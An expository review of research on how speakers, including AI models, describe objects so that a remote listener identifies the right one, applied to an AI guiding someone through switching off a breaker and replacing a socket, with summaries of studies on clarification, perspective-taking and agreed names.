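Hawkins and colleagues argued that the scripts were partly to blame. Speakers who know that there are things they can't see should say more to allow for them, and listeners may count on that. In their first experiment, 83 pairs of people played a similar game online, with the speaker typing descriptions of shapes that varied in colour and texture. In some rounds, curtains covered two of the nine cells on the speaker's screen but not on the listener's. When speakers could see no other object of the target's shape, they used an average of 1.25 more words if there were curtains. They added fewer words, 0.56 on average,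 when a visible object had the same shape as the target.

Listeners in this experiment chose the wrong object in only 2.5% of rounds, but the extra words were hardly needed, because the researchers never put an object of the target's shape behind a curtain. The second experiment was a harder test, using the objects from a 2003 study by Keysar, Lin and Barr, including a cassette tape that both people could see and a roll of sticky tape that only the listener could see. Some of the 116 speakers had to send the original scripted descriptions, such as "the tape", for the critical objects, and the others could write their own. Listeners moved the object that only they could see in 51% of the critical trials with the scripted wording and in 20% with the speakers' own wording.

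Speakers' own words therefore prevented more than half of the errors, but an error rate of one in five is still high for a job with live wires. Most of the remaining errors came from three of the eight sets of objects. The worst set involved a round hairbrush that both people could see and a hidden flat one. The two were so alike that nearly any extra detail about the first also fitted the second. Speakers were adding detail without knowing which detail would matter. At the breaker board, "the black kitchen switch with white lettering" is no clearer than "the kitchen switch" if both switches are black with white lettering.

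Position is safer, because two switches can't be in the same place. Hawkins and colleagues asked their speakers not to rely on position alone, so speakers who were free to use it might have done better. If the follower has already read out the labels, a guide who can't see the board can also mention a neighbouring switch, as in "the kitchen switch, directly below the one marked lights".

Listeners also adapted, and their error rate across both groups fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Participants found out about each error at once, because the game put the object back and prompted them to try again. But a follower who switches off the wrong breaker may get no such signal.

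### Words the follower knows

A description can fit exactly one object and still fail because the follower doesn't know a word in it. Dale and Reiter studied a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture. The written instructions mentioned "the lag screw", and one person often had to explain to the other that this was the long screw. Dale and Reiter also cite the researcher Bradley Goodman's point that it is no use asking for the magenta plug if the listener can't tell magenta from maroon.

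Their algorithm deals with this through a function called UserKnows, which reports whether the user knows that a property applies to an object, knows that it doesn't, or can't tell. A property rules out a distractor only if the user can tell that it doesn't apply. "Lag screw" would rule out nothing for a person who can't recognise one, so the program would move on to length. In IDAS itself, however, the function was only a stub that assumed users could see every property on the list, and the program had no way of gathering information about what they knew.

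An AI guide can learn something about which terms a person knows from the conversation. Someone who says "the RCD has tripped" probably knows what a residual current device is, while someone who says "the big switch at the end has gone down" has given the guide a description to reuse. But a person who knows one term may not know the next, and people may repeat a word they have read on the device without understanding it.

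The choice between a technical name and a plain description depends on how likely the follower is to know the name and on what happens if they don't. Suppose "the RCD" takes four seconds less to say than a plain description, but a follower who doesn't know the term asks about it, and explaining it takes 20 seconds. The technical name then saves time on average only if the follower is more than 80% likely to know it. This calculation assumes the follower will ask. As Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed, people sometimes pretend to understand, and a follower who guesses may switch off the wrong thing. When a mistake is dangerous, the guide can use both the name and a description, as in "the RCD, which is the wide switch with a test button on it".

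Words such as "long" and "small" cause a different problem because their meaning depends on what other objects are there. The two people assembling the furniture said "the long bolt", while the written instructions gave its length as 3¼ inches. Dale and Reiter suggest that writers use exact measurements because they can't predict what the reader will be looking at. A guide on a voice call is in much the same position. "The long bolt" is easy to use if the follower has two bolts of different lengths on the table, but if the longest one has rolled under a chair, the follower will pick up the wrong one without realizing it. An exact length avoids this, provided the follower has something to measure with.

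### How AI models describe things to people

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) tested a vision-language model's descriptions on human listeners. The model was Molmo-7B-D, a small open model from 2024. It received a photo with a box drawn around one object and had to describe that object. Three listeners heard each description in a synthetic voice and clicked on what they thought it meant. A description counted as successful if at least two of them clicked on the right object.

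Molmo's descriptions averaged 15.4 words and succeeded 75.2% of the time, while people's averaged 3.4 words and succeeded 92.5% of the time. For a bowl of sauce, Molmo wrote 20 words about the bowl's colour, border, contents and position in the picture, while a person wrote "bowl on bottom left". In a sample of 50 descriptions, the researchers judged about 13 words in each of Molmo's to be unnecessary. Wright and Suhr also cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, who found that other vision-language models of the time had the same two faults, giving too much detail but too little that distinguished the referent from similar objects.

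The researchers then trained the model in several ways. One was to reward it whenever a second model, acting as the listener, found the right object. In some other versions, the listener model pointed at its best guess after each word. In the rest, a model trained on eye-tracking data predicted where a person would look after each word. One of these gaze-based versions rewarded each word according to how much it reduced the distance between the predicted gaze and the object, as a fraction of the original distance. If the gaze starts 400 pixels from the bowl and the word "bottom" brings it to within 100, that word gets a reward of 0.75. A word that doesn't move the gaze gets no reward.

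| Who or what wrote the descriptions | Average words | Listeners found the object | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |
| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Molmo, rewarded when a model listener found the object | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| Molmo, rewarded if the predicted gaze ever reached the object | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Molmo, rewarded for each word that brought the predicted gaze closer | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |

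None of the trained versions was both as brief and as reliable as people. The version that wrote four words per description was about as accurate as the original model and much quicker to follow. The most accurate version wrote even more than the original. For a follower at a breaker board, 11 percentage points of accuracy matter far more than four seconds, so the longest descriptions may be better than the shortest. But a guide needn't trade brevity for accuracy, because the human descriptions did better on both.

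Another trained version told listeners that the bowl of sauce "is highlighted by a red box", a mistake that people would rarely make. The box showed the model which object to describe, but it wasn't in the listeners' picture. An AI guide could make the same kind of mistake if its software draws outlines or numbers on a photo and the follower sees the photo without them.

These results come from a small model that was already old when the study appeared, and larger models may well write better descriptions. People used position more than any other kind of detail, and only the version trained on the distance of the gaze also did so most of the time. But the speaker and listener saw the same photo, so "bottom left" meant the same place to both. Position words are less reliable when the follower is standing somewhere else.

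### Whose left?

*Computational Models of Referring* (van Deemter, 2016) uses an order from the Battle of Balaclava in 1854 to show how reference can fail. The British commander, Lord Raglan, ordered the cavalry to advance "to the front" and stop the Russians from carrying away captured guns. He was on high ground and meant some hills where he could see the guns. Lord Lucan, who received the order lower down, could see much less, and the only "front" he knew of was at the end of a valley lined with Russian artillery. He doubted the order and asked the messenger what it meant. The messenger waved vaguely and replied, "There is your enemy. There are your guns," but this answer depended on the same view that Lucan didn't have. The cavalry charged into the valley, with terrible losses.

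Left and right often cause smaller versions of this problem. A guide looking at a diagram of the front of a router may say "the left socket" to a follower leaning over the router from behind. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, explain why these words are harder than most. People can tell whether something is in front of another person by following that person's line of sight, but to tell whether it is on that person's left, they have to set aside their own view and mentally turn to face the same way. Adults usually get this right, but they take longer the further they have to mentally turn.

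Prunty and colleagues tested AI models as the listener in a version of Keysar and colleagues' grid task. Each model saw a grid of 16 cells, some with closed backs, and a person on the far side asked for an object, for example "the rightmost" one from that person's point of view. The table shows how often each model chose correctly when the instruction used a position word from the person's point of view.

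| Model | No hidden object fits the description | A hidden object also fits | "Topmost" or "bottommost" | "Leftmost" or "rightmost" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 37% | 85% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 66% | 17% | 76% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% | 39% | 1% |

OpenAI released all four models in 2024 or 2025, and much stronger ones were public by December 2026, but the gap between the columns is still informative. The best of the four, o3, handled left and right fairly well but did badly when it had to ignore an object that the speaker couldn't see. When the researchers gave the models the same grids as text, the pattern was similar, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the gap.

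A follower often stands at an angle to the camera rather than beside it or directly opposite, so a second test used other angles. The models saw a room from above, with a person standing in it and two symbols on the floor. They had to say which symbol the person would see on their left or right, given that a 6 could look like a 9 from where the person stood. When the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, all four models were right at least 75% of the time. When the two directions differed by 90 to 135 degrees, the best model was right 27% of the time. In a simpler version that asked only how one symbol looked to the person, o3 and o4-mini did better when the person faced exactly the opposite way than at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think these two models were using a shortcut, such as swapping left and right, which works at 180 degrees but fails at other angles.

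Other tests have had similar results. In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) showed several models 144 scenes with a small toy figure and an object. The models were good at identifying what was in the scene, worse at locating things in it and worst at describing how it looked to the figure. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether 103 models could work out how a string of characters would look to someone on the opposite side. Most scored below chance, and about three-quarters of the errors repeated the camera's view. The models did well when they only had to reason about what another person knows and better than chance when they only had to rotate the characters, but they failed when they had to do both.

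These tests show which words an AI guide should be careful with, but not how often it would say "left" when it should say "right", because none of them asked a model to give directions to a person. "Upper" and "lower" mean the same to everyone standing around an upright breaker board. They are less reliable for a device lying flat on a table, where "the top" could be the surface facing the ceiling or the edge furthest away. A label or a landmark on the object itself, as in "the socket nearest the power cable", means the same from every side. If the guide has to use left or right, it should say where the follower needs to be: "Stand in front of the open panel. It's on your left."

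## Getting the person to find the object before telling them to act

Once the guide has a description that fits only one switch, it can ask the follower to find and move the switch in one instruction or in two. "Switch off the lower breaker marked kitchen" has the follower do both before the guide hears anything back. "Find the lower breaker marked kitchen, but don't touch it yet" is an identification request, an utterance that asks the follower only to find an object, before any action on it. This takes an extra turn, but if the follower has gone to the wrong switch, the guide has a chance to learn this before anyone moves it.

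Splitting the instruction also makes "okay" less ambiguous. If the guide has only asked the person to find the switch, "okay" is unlikely to mean "I've switched it off". A person who can't see a lower row also has an obvious chance to say so.

### How people taught each other to build a water pump

Cohen (1984), in *The Pragmatics of Referring and the Modality of Communication*, measured how often people split instructions like this. Twenty-five students learned to assemble a toy water pump, and each of these experts then instructed a randomly chosen apprentice. Five pairs worked in each of five media: face to face, telephone, linked computer terminals, and audiotape and handwriting, which allowed no replies. The experts had practised face to face the day before, without knowing which medium they would get. In the telephone condition, the apprentice sat in another room with a speakerphone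 and both hands free, so the expert was much like a guide on a voice call.

Two trained coders labelled what each utterance asked the apprentice to do. Cohen's figures compare the telephone with the keyboard. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| What the expert asked for | Telephone (288 requests) | Keyboard (134 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Find a part | 35% (about 101) | 10% (about 13) |
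| Pick up a part | 16% (about 46) | 17% (about 23) |
| Turn a part the right way | 9% (about 26) | 8% (about 11) |
| Assemble parts | 25% (about 72) | 51% (about 68) |
| Other | 15% (about 43) | 13% (about 17) |

Both groups were building the same pump, so they needed about the same number of assembly requests. The telephone experts made more than twice as many requests in total, and identification requests, including questions about whether the apprentice had found a part, account for over half of the difference.

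To check whether experts made these requests only in response to trouble, Cohen also looked at how each expert first mentioned each of the pump's 12 parts. By telephone, the experts used identification requests for 40 of the 56 first mentions counted and went straight to an assembly instruction for only two. At the keyboard, they used identification requests for four of 56 and assembly instructions for 34. Four of the five telephone experts introduced at least nine parts with identification requests, and none of the keyboard experts did. Such a split would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The fifth telephone expert also worked in two steps, telling the apprentice to pick up nearly every part before saying where it went.

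People at keyboards did ask the other person to find the object as a separate step after something had gone wrong. In one exchange, assembly instructions went smoothly until the expert told the apprentice to put a "post" into a hole, and the apprentice didn't understand. The expert asked about "the red piece, with the four tiny projections?" and the apprentice replied OK. For the next part, the expert checked that the apprentice could see it before saying where it went, and then gradually returned to covering both in a single instruction. Cohen compares these shifts to changing gear in a car.

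If a guide waits for trouble before asking the person to find the object as a separate step, somebody has to notice the trouble. The apprentice knew that "post" made no sense, but a person who picks the wrong object without realizing it won't complain, and a guide that waits for a complaint won't check.

Cohen's results show that people on the telephone separate finding an object from acting on it, but not that this prevents mistakes. Apprentices in the pump dialogues sometimes picked out the wrong part. Cohen cites unpublished work by Fertig that found no significant difference between the media in how often people misunderstood each other, though with five pairs in each medium, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The better argument for an identification request at a breaker board is that a finger on the wrong switch does no harm until the person flips it.

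### Asking without saying "find"

Only about 2% of the telephone experts' requests to identify a part came close to a plain instruction to look for something. A quarter took the form "there's a black o-ring", and another 12% were fragments such as "the smallest of the red pieces?" But the experts who wrote their instructions by hand often used forms like "Find the rubber ring."

Apprentices understood the indirect versions because both people knew the job was to assemble the pump, so there was little reason to mention a ring unless the apprentice should look for it. Cohen points out that the same reasoning also makes the sentence a request to pick up the ring, unless both people know of a reason not to, such as the ring being hot. This is risky at the breaker board, where a follower who knows the aim is to cut the power may hear "There's a switch in the lower row marked kitchen" as a cue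 to flip it. The guide should therefore say outright that the follower is only to find the switch for now. Cohen suspects people avoid such blunt instructions for fear of sounding condescending, but a short reason ("there are two that look alike") makes them easier to accept.

### Guides that speak and guides that type

Cohen did not try to establish why people at keyboards merged the two steps. One likely reason is that changing speakers takes more effort in typed chat than in speech. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people writing emails and letters similarly put more into each message before they look for a response.

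Effort explains the keyboard results fairly well, but the handwritten instructions are harder to explain. Their writers could get no response, yet they often separated finding a part from acting on it. Many described and labelled all the parts first, as printed assembly instructions do. A separate "find" step can evidently help a reader keep things in order even when nobody checks the result. The handwritten instructions also show that written language doesn't force people to merge the steps. Cohen attributes the merging to live typing, in which people pack as much as they can into a small space.

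An AI guide can write messages with almost no effort, so it has less reason than a human typist to put several steps in one message. The follower still has to read every message and type replies, perhaps with a screwdriver in one hand. A guide that types can reduce that work by asking the follower to find an object first only when the object has lookalikes. After asking, it should wait for a reply before sending the next instruction. If "find the lower kitchen switch" and "turn it off" are both on the screen, the follower can do both before replying.

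A speaking guide can pause after asking the person to find the object, as the telephone experts did. A voice assistant may not do this by default, because its language model was trained largely on written text and could give spoken instructions the way people type them. Cohen's study can't show whether this happens, because all its participants were human, and Cohen warns that people may talk to machines differently.

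### Giving a description in instalments

Speakers can divide the description as well as the instruction. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call each part of a description an "installment" when the speaker pauses for the listener to accept it before going on. In one of their examples, from Cohen's pump calls, the expert said "Put that over the hole on the side of that tube", paused for a "yeah", and then added that it was the hole nearest the top. The apprentice said "yeah" before hearing which hole was meant, so the reply could confirm only that the apprentice had found the tube.

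The order of the instalments therefore matters. If a guide starts with "Find a switch marked kitchen", the follower may settle on the upper one and say "got it", and the guide then has to change the follower's mind by adding "in the lower row". It is safer to start with the detail that distinguishes the intended switch from the other one: "There are two rows. Look only at the lower one." Once the follower accepts that, "Now find kitchen in that row" can fit only one switch. If the follower gets stuck, the guide also knows which part of the description failed.

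Thompson (2009) models splitting descriptions into instalments as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. A simpler calculation shows why the medium matters. Suppose a description has three parts that each take three seconds to say, and the follower fails to understand each part one time in ten but always says so. If the guide gives all three parts at once, the follower understands the whole description 73% of the time, and if not, the guide repeats all of it. If the guide gives the parts in instalments, it repeats only the part that failed, but it has to wait for a reply after each part instead of once at the end.

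| | All at once | In three instalments |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply takes 1 second | 13.7 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Each reply takes 10 seconds | 26.1 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Each reply takes 1 second, and the follower fails to understand one part in five | 19.5 seconds | 15.0 seconds |

When replies are quick, giving an instruction in instalments, with the object first and the action second, takes no longer than giving it all at once, and it saves time if the description is hard to follow. When replies are slow, instalments take much longer. This comparison doesn't account for people who misunderstand the description without realizing it. Whether the guide catches their mistake depends on what it accepts as a reply.

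### From silence to a photo

How much a reply tells the guide depends on how much likelier it is to come from a follower with the right switch than from one with the wrong switch. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(reply | right switch) / *P*(reply | wrong switch)

Suppose the guide has asked the follower to find the lower kitchen switch and thinks there is a 90% chance (odds of 9 to 1) that the follower has found it. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

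| What the guide gets | Chance of this with the right switch | Chance of this with the wrong switch | Guide's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5% | 10% | 82% |
| "Okay" | 95% | 90% | 90.5% |
| A read-back: "the lower one marked kitchen" | 95% | 60% | 93% |
| A detail the guide did not mention: "the label above it says lights" | 95% | 5% | 99.4% |
| A photo that shows a finger on the lower switch | 98% | 2% | 99.8% |

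On a voice call, silence is weak evidence that the follower hasn't found the switch, because they may still be looking. An "okay" is almost no evidence that they have found the right one, because followers with the wrong switch say it nearly as often. It is even less useful to the guide in the original example, who said "the one marked kitchen" without knowing that there were two. If the follower picked one of the two at random, the chance that it was the right one is 50% both before and after the "okay".

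In a read-back, the follower repeats or describes what they understood, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control. This catches misheard words. If the follower missed "lower", they will probably read back "the one marked kitchen", and the guide can hear that the word is missing. A read-back doesn't catch the mistake if the follower heard every word and then looked at the wrong row.

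A detail that the guide did not mention is much stronger evidence, provided that it differs between the two switches. "It's black" would not help, because both are black. The guide can ask, "What does the label directly above it say?", but it needs to know the right answer already, which it will if the follower read out all the labels earlier.

A photo is the strongest evidence if the guide reads it correctly. But if an AI guide reports a finger on the lower switch in 20% of the photos where the finger is on the upper one, the photo raises its confidence only to about 98%, less than the spoken detail did. All of this evidence shows only whether the guide and the follower mean the same switch. If the guide has chosen the wrong switch, the socket will still be live even if they agree.

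The way the follower speaks can also be evidence of whether they have found the object. Fox Tree and Clark (2013) note that spoken feedback gives a director information beyond the words themselves, although it also lets in distractions, such as background noise, that the two people then have to talk about. A slow "okay..." after a long pause is a good reason to ask another question. An AI guide that works only from a transcript can miss this hesitation because "okay" is written the same way however it is said.

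### How often AI models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found that language models tend to presume common ground. The researchers took 300 conversations between people, covering emotional support, English lessons and requests for charity donations. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, given the conversation up to that point. The researchers then compared how often the person and the model asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the other person had said. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to do these things. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. In the emotional support conversations, supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did.

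A prompt designed to close this gap had mixed results. In the emotional support conversations, it raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. Requests for clarification rose only to 1.2%, and they didn't come at the points where people had asked for clarification. In the same study, training models on people's preferences between answers reduced this kind of behaviour. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its rates are out of date.

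In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real use from two services running OpenAI models. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. In a third dataset, where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of their turns. But users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models, compared with 3% with the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The comparison is rough because the three datasets cover different tasks.

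Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In one set of logs, users corrected or rephrased something in 12% of opening turns. After a turn like that, they did so again in the next turn 30% of the time.

To compare models, Shaikh and colleagues built a test called RIFTS from about 1,700 opening messages users had sent to a chatbot. Some called for a clarifying or follow-up question, and others needed only an answer. The models tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They correctly asked nothing 96% of the time when no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question only 2% of the time when one was. Their average score was 23%, below the 33% the researchers give for random choice.

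RIFTS probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. A program sorted the messages by predicting how users would react, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. For example, it marked "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing clarification, though a model could reasonably answer that straight away. The same program also raised the small Llama model's score to 54% by adding an instruction to ask a question when it predicted that one was needed. The models could evidently ask when told to, but recognising when to ask was harder.

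All of these tests used text alone. In *RAcQUEt*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) tested vision-language models on a problem much closer to the two kitchen switches. They wrote 500 questions about photos, each of which fitted several objects in its photo, such as "What color is the bus?" for a street with three buses. They sorted the answers into three groups. In an explicit answer, the model asked which bus the person meant or described more than one. In an implicit answer, it chose one bus but identified it ("the bus in the middle is blue"), so the person could object. In a high-risk answer, it gave a color without saying which bus it meant ("The bus is red").

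Four people answered a sample of 25 questions, and 91% of their answers were explicit. The best model, GPT-4o, gave explicit answers to 43% of the questions. Several open models gave high-risk answers to more than 79%. About half of the people's explicit answers were questions, while the models listed several objects but did not ask which one the person meant. GPT-4o gave explicit answers more often when "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" was added, but it still rarely asked.

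The models had often identified the other objects. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, 69% of its responses mentioned more than one candidate somewhere, but its final answers rarely did. An AI guide could fail in the same way. If a follower sends a photo of the board and asks, "Is the kitchen switch off?", the model may detect both switches but answer about only one.

When models described only one object, it was the largest or the most central one about 77% of the time, compared with roughly half for random choice. In pictures of two people of similar size and position, GPT-4o almost always described both when asked what "the person" was wearing. A photo of the whole board might therefore produce a better answer than a close-up centred on the upper switch. All the models that Testoni and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones are now public,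 so the percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. The three groups of answers are still a good way to test an assistant. A person can send it a photo with two matching switches and see whether it asks which one they mean.

### When checking gets in the way

A guide that questions every reply would be slow and annoying, and the follower might start saying yes without listening. *An Evaluation of Strategies for Selective Utterance Verification* (Smith, 1997) measured this trade-off with the Circuit Fix-It Shop, an early voice system that helped people repair a circuit in an electronics kit by telling them to set switches, connect wires and report what a small display showed. Eight users successfully completed 118 of 141 conversations with it. Speech recognition was poor, and the system misinterpreted 18.5% of their 2,840 utterances.

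Smith's remedy was to have the system sometimes ask a question such as "Did you mean to say that the switch is up?" The system could err by accepting an incorrect meaning (an under-verification) or by questioning a correct one (an over-verification). Smith used the recorded conversations to compare four rules for deciding when to ask.

| When the system checks | Wrong meanings accepted, as a share of utterances | Unneeded checks |
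|---|---|---|
| When it is unsure of the words | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| When the reply is not one it expected | 1.4% | 31.8% |
| Only when both are true | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| As in the row above, but also whenever it is unsure of the words in a report about the display | 3.7% | 9.8% |

The system measured its confidence by how much it had to change the words it heard to make a grammatical sentence. A reply counted as expected if it continued the task normally, such as "done" after "Put the switch up." Users spoke about 20 times per conversation, so under the first rule the system would have asked roughly four unneeded questions per conversation and let through one misunderstanding every two conversations. Under the third rule, it would have asked only one or two unneeded questions per conversation but let through about one misunderstanding in each. Smith preferred the third rule. These results are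 simulated and assume that every check would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

All four rules test whether the system understood what the user said, not whether the user found the right object. If a user at a breaker board switches off the upper breaker by mistake and says "done", the reply is clear and expected, so none of the rules would lead to a question. Better speech recognition wouldn't help, because the system would already have the word right.

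The fourth rule still contains a useful idea. The designers knew in advance that the repair depended on correct reports about the display, so they made the system more careful about those reports, even when the reply was expected. A guide can likewise decide before it speaks which objects the person should find in a separate step. The breaker needs that step because two switches share a label, and turning off the wrong one leaves the socket live. The guide can skip it for the screws on the socket's cover, since the follower has to undo them all and can start with any of them.

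## Keeping the names of things stable over a long job

Replacing a socket might take an hour, during which the guide will mention the lower kitchen switch repeatedly. The first mention needs a description that rules out the upper switch. Later, "the bottom switch" may be enough, because the follower remembers which switch those words meant before. These later mentions fail if the guide and follower remember different things or if the guide starts using other words.

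### How a description turns into a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs measured this change in the experiment behind their account of reference. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, a black figure built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times with the same figures in new orders, which took about 25 minutes in total.

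One director first described a figure as looking like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth trial, the director called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first trial and 8 in the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Exchanges in which the director gave one phrase and the matcher accepted it straight away rose from 18% of placements in the first trial to 84% in the last. The short names were also accurate, since only 2% of the figures ended up in the wrong place.

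Some of the saving in words could have come from elimination, because there is less to rule out when only a few cards are left. In the first trial, descriptions shortened by an average of 4.6 words per position as pairs worked through the cards. In the sixth trial, they shortened by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. By then the pairs were using names they had already agreed on, which worked however many cards were left.

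Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) describes a chat-window version of the task in which descriptions also got shorter, so the replies needn't be spoken. A guide can therefore rely on a short name once the follower has accepted it and picked out the right object with it, but not merely because the guide has said it many times.

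In 1996, Brennan and Clark used the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between two speakers on what to call a thing and how to see it. A pair that calls a shape "the ice skater" has also agreed to see it as a skater, where another pair might see a dancer. Even for common objects, they found only a 10% chance that people in two different conversations would choose the same term, though people mostly kept to the same terms within a conversation. If the follower hands the phone to someone else halfway through the job, the guide should go back to full descriptions, because the newcomer wasn't there when the two agreed on the names.

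People also adjust these names when they need to. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016) recount in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* that Brennan and Clark's speakers switched from "shoe" to a more specific name like "penny loafer" when there was more than one kind of shoe. Speakers who had needed a specific name often kept using it when they no longer needed it. That habit suits a guide who keeps saying "bottom", because the upper switch is still there.

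### Which screw "the screw" means

Some words come to refer to a different object during a job without anyone deciding this. In *The Representation and Use Of Focus In Dialogue Understanding*, Grosz (1977) worked out how a computer could track these changes. Grosz drew on dialogues in which an expert guided an apprentice through work on an air compressor, and the two usually had only a limited view of each other.

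In one dialogue, the apprentice has to remove the compressor's flywheel. The expert tells her to loosen the two setscrews that hold it to the shaft and then pull it off. She loosens them, but the wheel won't move, so the expert tells her to use a wheelpuller, a tool with jaws and a screw through the middle. The expert then mentions "the screw in the center" and, a few words later, just "the screw". Before that, the last screws either of them had mentioned were the setscrews, but the expert meant the one on the tool. Grosz explains in *Focusing in Dialog* that the setscrews were no longer candidates for what "the screw" meant because the step that involved them was over.

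A program that always chose the most recently mentioned screw would get this wrong. Grosz's design divided the program's knowledge into "focus spaces", each holding the objects that matter during one part of the dialogue. The program used a model of the task to decide when to move from one space to another. It gave priority to the objects in focus when working out what "the screw" meant.

The meaning of "it" also depends on the task. When the expert says "pull it off", the nearest single object in the sentence is the shaft, but "it" means the flywheel, because that is the part to be removed in this step. A few turns later, the "it" in "Do you know how to use it?" means the wheelpuller.

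This works only while both parties are on the same step and looking at the same thing. Earlier in the dialogue, the apprentice could find only one of the two setscrews. The expert explained twice where to look before the apprentice realised she had been looking at the wrong wheel, the motor pulley. Grosz found that people usually talk as if the other person has followed every shift of attention, and notice a difference only when something fairly serious doesn't fit. Both parties also need to know the equipment. Some people who have never seen a wheelpuller can't understand the expert's last instruction, because they don't know the tool has a screw.

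The same confusion can happen with a socket. Two screws hold its faceplate to the wall, and others on the back clamp the wires. Suppose the guide thinks the plate is off and says "loosen the screws", meaning the ones that clamp the wires. A follower who has undone only one plate screw will think the guide means the other plate screw. If the follower then says "done", the guide will wrongly believe the wires are free. The guide can avoid this by calling them "the plate screws" and "the wire screws" from the start, or by asking the follower to report when each step is finished.

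Grosz's experts and apprentices also started with different words for the same parts. The experts tended to name parts by function, such as "pump" and "cooling fins". An apprentice who could see the parts but didn't know what they did called them the "thing with flanges" and the "little ribby things". The expert asked him to point at the thing with flanges before confirming that it was the pump. After this check, the two could use either name.

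### When parts are joined, moved or switched off

Ibarra and Tanenhaus tested what happens to an agreed name when a part becomes a piece of something larger. Nine pairs of students built animals from puzzle pieces without seeing each other's work. They first collected the pieces from a bin, not knowing what they would build, and then attached them to an unfinished body. One pair called a piece "the wrench" while collecting it and "the leg" once they were building a lion.

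Pairs changed the main noun for a piece more often while building than while collecting. Abrupt changes, with no earlier mention of the new name, were also more typical of building. On 16 occasions, a pair renamed a piece for its place in the animal, such as "the leg", and then found that the piece didn't fit there. Every time, they went back to the old name.

The students could rename pieces easily because both knew they were now building an animal. A follower who doesn't know what the finished assembly should look like lacks that help. If the guide switches from "the loose cable" to "the supply cable" once the follower has connected it, the follower may look for a second cable. The guide can make the change explicit in one sentence: "The loose cable is connected now, so I'll call it the supply cable."

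In a second experiment, pairs slid pictures around a puzzle board, and a move sometimes uncovered a new picture. A pair that had agreed to call a tangram "the camel" might uncover an ordinary drawing of a camel. Speakers added more detail when a picture like this appeared, and it made no difference how often they had used the old name. Similarly, if the follower finds a second breaker board in the garage with its own kitchen switch, a name that has worked for half an hour may now fit two objects.

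The pieces in these experiments didn't change state, but many parts in a repair do, and a name based on a part's state can then stop identifying it. "The one that's off" picks out a single breaker until another one trips. When the follower pulls the socket out and turns it round to reach the wires, the terminal on the left moves to the right. "Live wire" is an especially awkward name, because in Britain it refers to a particular conductor whether or not it is carrying power. If the guide keeps using it after the power is off, when the wire should be safe, the follower may stop hearing "live" as a warning. "The brown wire" avoids this because the colour stays the same.

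### GPT-5.2 as guide, over four rounds

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether an AI model can build up agreed names as people do. The study closely followed the 1986 task, but used 12 pictures of baskets instead of tangrams. The matcher also had a few extra baskets, so that the last ones would not be easy to identify. The 89 pairs communicated by typed chat with no limit on turns, and kept the same roles for four rounds. The researchers tried all four combinations of people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

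| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Baskets placed correctly in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | Up 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | Down 15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | Down 1.1 points, too little to count as a trend |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | Down 5.3 points |

Human pairs ended above 90% and used about 75 fewer words with each round. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another referred back to "the one we worked hard on last time".

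GPT-5.2 directing a person is the combination most like a remote AI guide with a human follower. It started slightly ahead of the human pairs, but at a steady loss of 15.3 points a round, it would fall to about 39% by the fourth. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. After the first round, the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. It also kept changing its wording, so its descriptions in rounds three and four shared fewer and fewer words with the previous ones.

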